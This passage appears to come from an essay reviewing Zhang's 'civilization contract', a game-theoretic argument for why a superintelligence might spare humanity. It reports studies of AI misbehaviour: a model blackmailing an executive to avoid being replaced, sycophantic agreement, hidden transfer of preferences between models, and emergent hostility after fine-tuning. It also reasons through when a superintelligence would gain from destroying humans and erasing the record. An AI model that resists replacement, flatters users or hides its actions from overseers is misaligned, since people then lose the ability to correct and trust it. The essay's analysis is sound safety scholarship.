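Some of the evidence also supports Zhang. Hiring has fallen most in editing, customer service and visual design, which produce text or images and used to give many people their first jobs. Caixin's *The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026) describes a Harvard paper in which firms that adopted AI similarly hired fewer junior staff and spared senior ones. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized a case in which an arbitrator ruled that replacing an employee with AI was not a valid reason for dismissal and awarded the employee 791,815 yuan.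 But as Stephen G. notes, firms can often get around such protections by not replacing people who leave and by using short-term contracts.

AI is not the only cause of China's youth unemployment. The official rate reached 18.9% in August 2025, but under an older method it had already reached 21.3% in mid-2023, when few firms made much use of AI. Weak demand for workers was part of the problem, and training alone cannot fix that, because a better-trained graduate still needs an employer with an opening. UBJ would create jobs directly, but somebody has to fund them every year, and many local governments in China already struggle to pay their existing staff. Stephen G. reports that some civil servants who were once promised at least six months' wages a year can now count on only three.

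## What happens when a technology outruns a society's ability to control it?

Zhang also worries about technologies that arrive before a society knows how to control them. He imagines Genghis Khan with atomic bombs. The 13th-century Mongols had a disciplined army and a fast courier system, but they would have had no rival with the same weapon to deter them and no rules about when to hold back.

The real history of the bomb complicates this example. The United States had the physicists and the industry to build the weapon itself, and it still bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test in July 1945. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. So the society that invented the bomb wasn't ready for it either, and building even these basic controls took about 25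 years and some luck. Since some delay seems to be normal, the important question is how much permanent damage a technology can do in the meantime.

### Three gifts from a superintelligence

Zhang then imagines a superintelligence that gives humans fusion power, brain-computer interfaces and immortality. These cases help show how an institution might fail, but because they aren't historical evidence, we can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

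Cheap fusion power would threaten the finances of governments that depend on oil and gas revenue. Iraq's government, for example, gets about 90% of its revenue from oil and uses it to pay millions of employees and pensioners. It would have to build a tax system while losing the money it needs to pay tax collectors. However, even if a superintelligence designed a fusion reactor, building the reactors would still take time. France expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis using technology that already worked, and it still needed about 15 years to build most of its plants.

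Judges assume that nobody can read a witness's thoughts, and that people who sign a contract have made up their own minds. Brain-computer interfaces that read or alter thoughts would undermine both assumptions. Chile acted early, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator.

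Immortality would break pension systems. Suppose people work from 20 to 60 and die at 80, so that 100 workers support 50 pensioners. If people stop dying but still retire at 60, those 100 workers support 100 pensioners after 20 years and 200 after 60. A government could abolish retirement, but this would end generational turnover. Politics would lose that turnover too. China began its market reforms two years after Mao died, and it is hard to imagine them under an immortal Mao.

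### The civilization contract

All three gifts depend on the superintelligence being friendly. Zhang uses his civilization contract to try to explain why the superintelligence might at least leave humans alive.

He models it on the social contract, the idea that people accept rules because everyone is safer with them. In the version of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1651), even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a plot or with the help of others, so everybody has a reason to give up violence in exchange for safety. This works only between rough equals. Humans could not threaten a superintelligence, so it would gain little from such a bargain. Zhang replaces the missing threat with one from the future:

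1. Humans create superintelligence 1.0, which becomes powerful enough to destroy them.
2. Later, 1.0 meets a more intelligent successor, 2.0, which could destroy 1.0 just as easily.
3. A record exists of how each intelligence treated its predecessor, and 2.0 can read it.
4. If 1.0 destroyed humanity, 2.0 has a precedent for destroying 1.0. If 1.0 spared humanity, 2.0 has a precedent for mercy.
5. 2.0 expects to meet 3.0 one day, so it has the same reason to follow the better precedent.

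In this argument, 1.0 spares humans out of self-interest. Nobody signs the "contract", so it is closer to a custom that each generation keeps because it expects the next to keep it too.

The record also includes humans. They have no creator to have mistreated, but every other species of great ape, their close and less powerful relatives, is now endangered or critically endangered. A superintelligence could decide that humans' treatment of other apes sets a precedent for how it should treat humans.

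Zhang thinks such a contract would bind machines better than it binds humans, because machines can last much longer. The history of the Black Hills shows how people can die before a court rules on an agreement they broke. The United States guaranteed the land to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, but Congress took it in 1877. The record survived, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation for the Sioux, who refused the money because they wanted the land. Everyone who had made the 1877 decision was long dead by then, whereas a machine that broke a treaty might still be running when the judgment came.

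Game theory gives this contrast some support. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied games in which some players stay for a long time and others only briefly. The short-run players don't care about the future, so they choose what is best for them at the moment, which limits the outcomes the group can reach. In Zhang's contract, humans are the short-run players. A human generation that would benefit from trying to shut 1.0 down has little reason under the contract to hold back.

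It is also unclear whether machines will last long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT about two years later. A superintelligence might find a way to last longer, but the argument only assumes that it would.

### When would the contract hold?

A simple condition helps to test the argument. It is not Zhang's own, and it leaves out a lot. Let G be what 1.0 gains by breaking the contract, p the chance that it meets a stronger successor, q the chance that this successor punishes the breach, and L what 1.0 loses if that happens. If 1.0 cares only about its own gains and losses, the contract holds only if:

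p × q × L > G

Suppose that G is 10 and L is 100, in whatever units 1.0 cares about. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the expected loss is 20, so 1.0 does better by sparing humans. The other rows of the table show how easily this can change:

| Situation | p | q | Expected loss | Does the contract hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | Yes |
| 1.0 builds no successor, and nobody else can | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | No |
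| 1.0 builds no successor, but a rival might | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 | No |
| 1.0 shapes its successor's values | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | No |
| 1.0 has a 90% chance of erasing the record undetected | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 | No |

The contract gives 1.0 a reason not to build a successor, since 2.0 is the only thing it has to fear. Anything powerful enough to destroy humanity could probably also stop humans from building a competitor. One reply is that 1.0 can't control what exists elsewhere in the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that powerful civilizations or AIs may already exist, and that it may be prudent for a new superintelligence to respect their norms. This possibility would keep p above zero, though nobody knows by how much.

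Shaping a successor's values may be easier than it sounds, because AI companies already use models to produce training data for other models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers contained no mention of owls. This worked only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. Still, it shows that one model can pass a preference to another through data that looks harmless to people. If 2.0 inherited 1.0's values this way, it might judge 1.0's actions acceptable.

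Economists have studied whether records of the past can be trusted in "dynastic" games, which *Dynastic Repeated Games* describes as games between entities that outlive any individual player, such as firms, political parties or feuding families. In *Communication in Dynastic Repeated Games*, Luca Anderlini and Roger Lagunoff (2005) looked at newcomers who can't observe the past and depend on what their predecessors tell them. When the predecessors report one after another, they have strong incentives to whitewash what happened. Honest reporting then requires a "neutral historian", a player who checks the others' reports and has nothing to gain either way. If 1.0 had destroyed humanity, it might be the only historian left, and it could leave the ruins in place and blame a nuclear war.

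Zhang could answer that L should be enormous, because 1.0 risks its existence. With L at 10,000, the contract in the example would hold even if p times q were only 0.002. But G can grow for the same reason, because if humans might shut 1.0 down or build a rival, removing them also protects its existence.

Delay also weakens the threat, so a long life helps only if 1.0 gives enough weight to the distant future. Suppose 2.0 arrives after 50 years and 1.0 discounts the future by 2% a year. The expected loss of 20 in the first row then shrinks to about 7, and the contract fails.

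### Cooperation between generations

Each superintelligence in Zhang's chain overlaps with the next. Kandori (1992) studied cooperation under this condition in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, and proved that an organization run by a sequence of mortal members can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if the members live and overlap for long enough.

Imagine a law firm in which junior lawyers do the hard work and senior ones take it easy. The juniors accept this because they expect to be senior one day. If a junior refuses to work, the others can deny that person an easy time as a senior. Punishing someone can also be unpleasant for the punishers, so in Kandori's proof they receive their reward after the offender has died and can't share in it.

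This partly supports Zhang's argument, because it shows that a chain of generations can cooperate without any one player living forever. But it also weakens his contrast between humans and machines, because mortal players can cooperate too if they overlap for long enough.

But the members of Kandori's organization have something to offer each other. In Zhang's forecast of a society split into a 1% and a 99%, most humans have no work that anybody needs, so it is hard to see what a superintelligence would lose if they stopped cooperating. Kandori also shows only that cooperation is possible, and the same game can have bad outcomes that are just as stable. If every superintelligence expects its successor to destroy it no matter how it behaves, none gains anything by showing mercy.

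The contract also needs a shared rule about which punishments are legitimate. If 2.0 destroys 1.0 for killing humans, 3.0 has to decide whether this was justice or another breach, since 2.0 has destroyed its own predecessor. A 2.0 that is unsure how 3.0 will judge it may prefer to do nothing, which would lower q.

The chain also needs to have no known end. Suppose everyone knows that 5.0 will be the most intelligent system physics allows. No later system will judge 5.0, so it has no reason to respect the precedent out of fear. 4.0 can work this out, so it expects no reward for good behavior, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier system, back to 1.0. Uncertainty about the limit would help, because no system could be sure it was the last.

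### Claude's agreement

Zhang discussed the theory with Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and Claude agreed with it. Claude's agreement is very little evidence about whether the contract would work. A superintelligence would agree to the contract whether it planned to keep it or break it, because it would lose nothing by agreeing. Unlike 1.0, Claude also has no realistic opportunity to destroy humanity, so nobody can see what it would give up to keep its word.

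Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in all five AI assistants they tested. When users questioned correct answers from an early Claude model, it nearly always admitted to mistakes it hadn't made. Newer models may do better, but anyone testing a theory on one should at least present it as someone else's idea and ask for objections.

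Behavior is better evidence than opinions, even in a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive planned to shut them down and replace them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of the runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4. But the result fits the worry about p, because the model tried to avoid being replaced instead of trying to earn a successor's good opinion.

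Zhang says that the contract needs improving, and the condition above suggests where he could start. Independent groups could keep copies of the record where no single system can reach them all, which would raise q. Having several superintelligences of similar strength at once might also help, because they could punish each other immediately, without waiting for a successor. This would be much closer to Hobbes's original contract. But they might reach an agreement that leaves humans out.

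Other Chinese scholars are also trying to apply contracts to superintelligence. In April 2026, two research centers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a report on "intelligent-contract ethics", which they present as a way to bridge the gap between superintelligence and future humanity (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics*, 2026). In June, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) also drew on social contract theory in a second Fudan report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Both reports parallel Zhang's proposal, but neither is a review of his book.

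### AI as heir to human conduct

Zhang has a second reason to think that the way humans behave now will affect how a superintelligence treats them. He sees AI as humanity's child. Because it learns from human culture, he argues, it inherits the way humans treat one another.

Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, takes a similar view in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Questions of the AI Era") (Tang, 2026). He calls AI a mirror image of human intelligence and argues that human deception, plunder and war will inevitably carry over into its thinking. He concludes that people must build humane relationships with each other before they can have a good one with AI. But he also thinks that today's AI lacks morality and emotion, which people develop by dealing with each other and not just by reading. If he is right, AI could learn a lot about kindness from human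 texts and still not be kind.

There is some experimental evidence that models can pick up a general character from examples of bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The researchers trained another copy on the same kind of code, but in these examples the users had asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the intention behind the conduct seems to have mattered more than the code.

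This supports Zhang up to a point. But the original GPT-4o had also learned from a huge amount of human writing, presumably including plenty of cruelty, and it gave almost no such answers before the extra training. A model's behavior therefore depends heavily on what its developers do after it has learned from human writing, and isn't simply an average of everything people have written. This puts more of the responsibility on a few companies than the image of AI as humanity's child suggests.

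Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that AI resembles humans very deeply. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports on his September 2026 essay about AI as an alien kind of mind. Pachocki argues that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that the process that produces its intelligence is very different from the one that produced the human brain. He also says that no laboratory has really solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. His essay is an expert's opinion, not a study, but it is a reason to be careful about comparing AI to a child, since children share their parents' biology as well as their culture.

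If Pachocki is right, the contract may be more useful to Zhang than the idea of inheritance, because 1.0 could respond to a threat without resembling humans, as long as it cared about its own future. But the threat still depends on 2.0 caring about what happened to humans, and an even more alien mind might not care.
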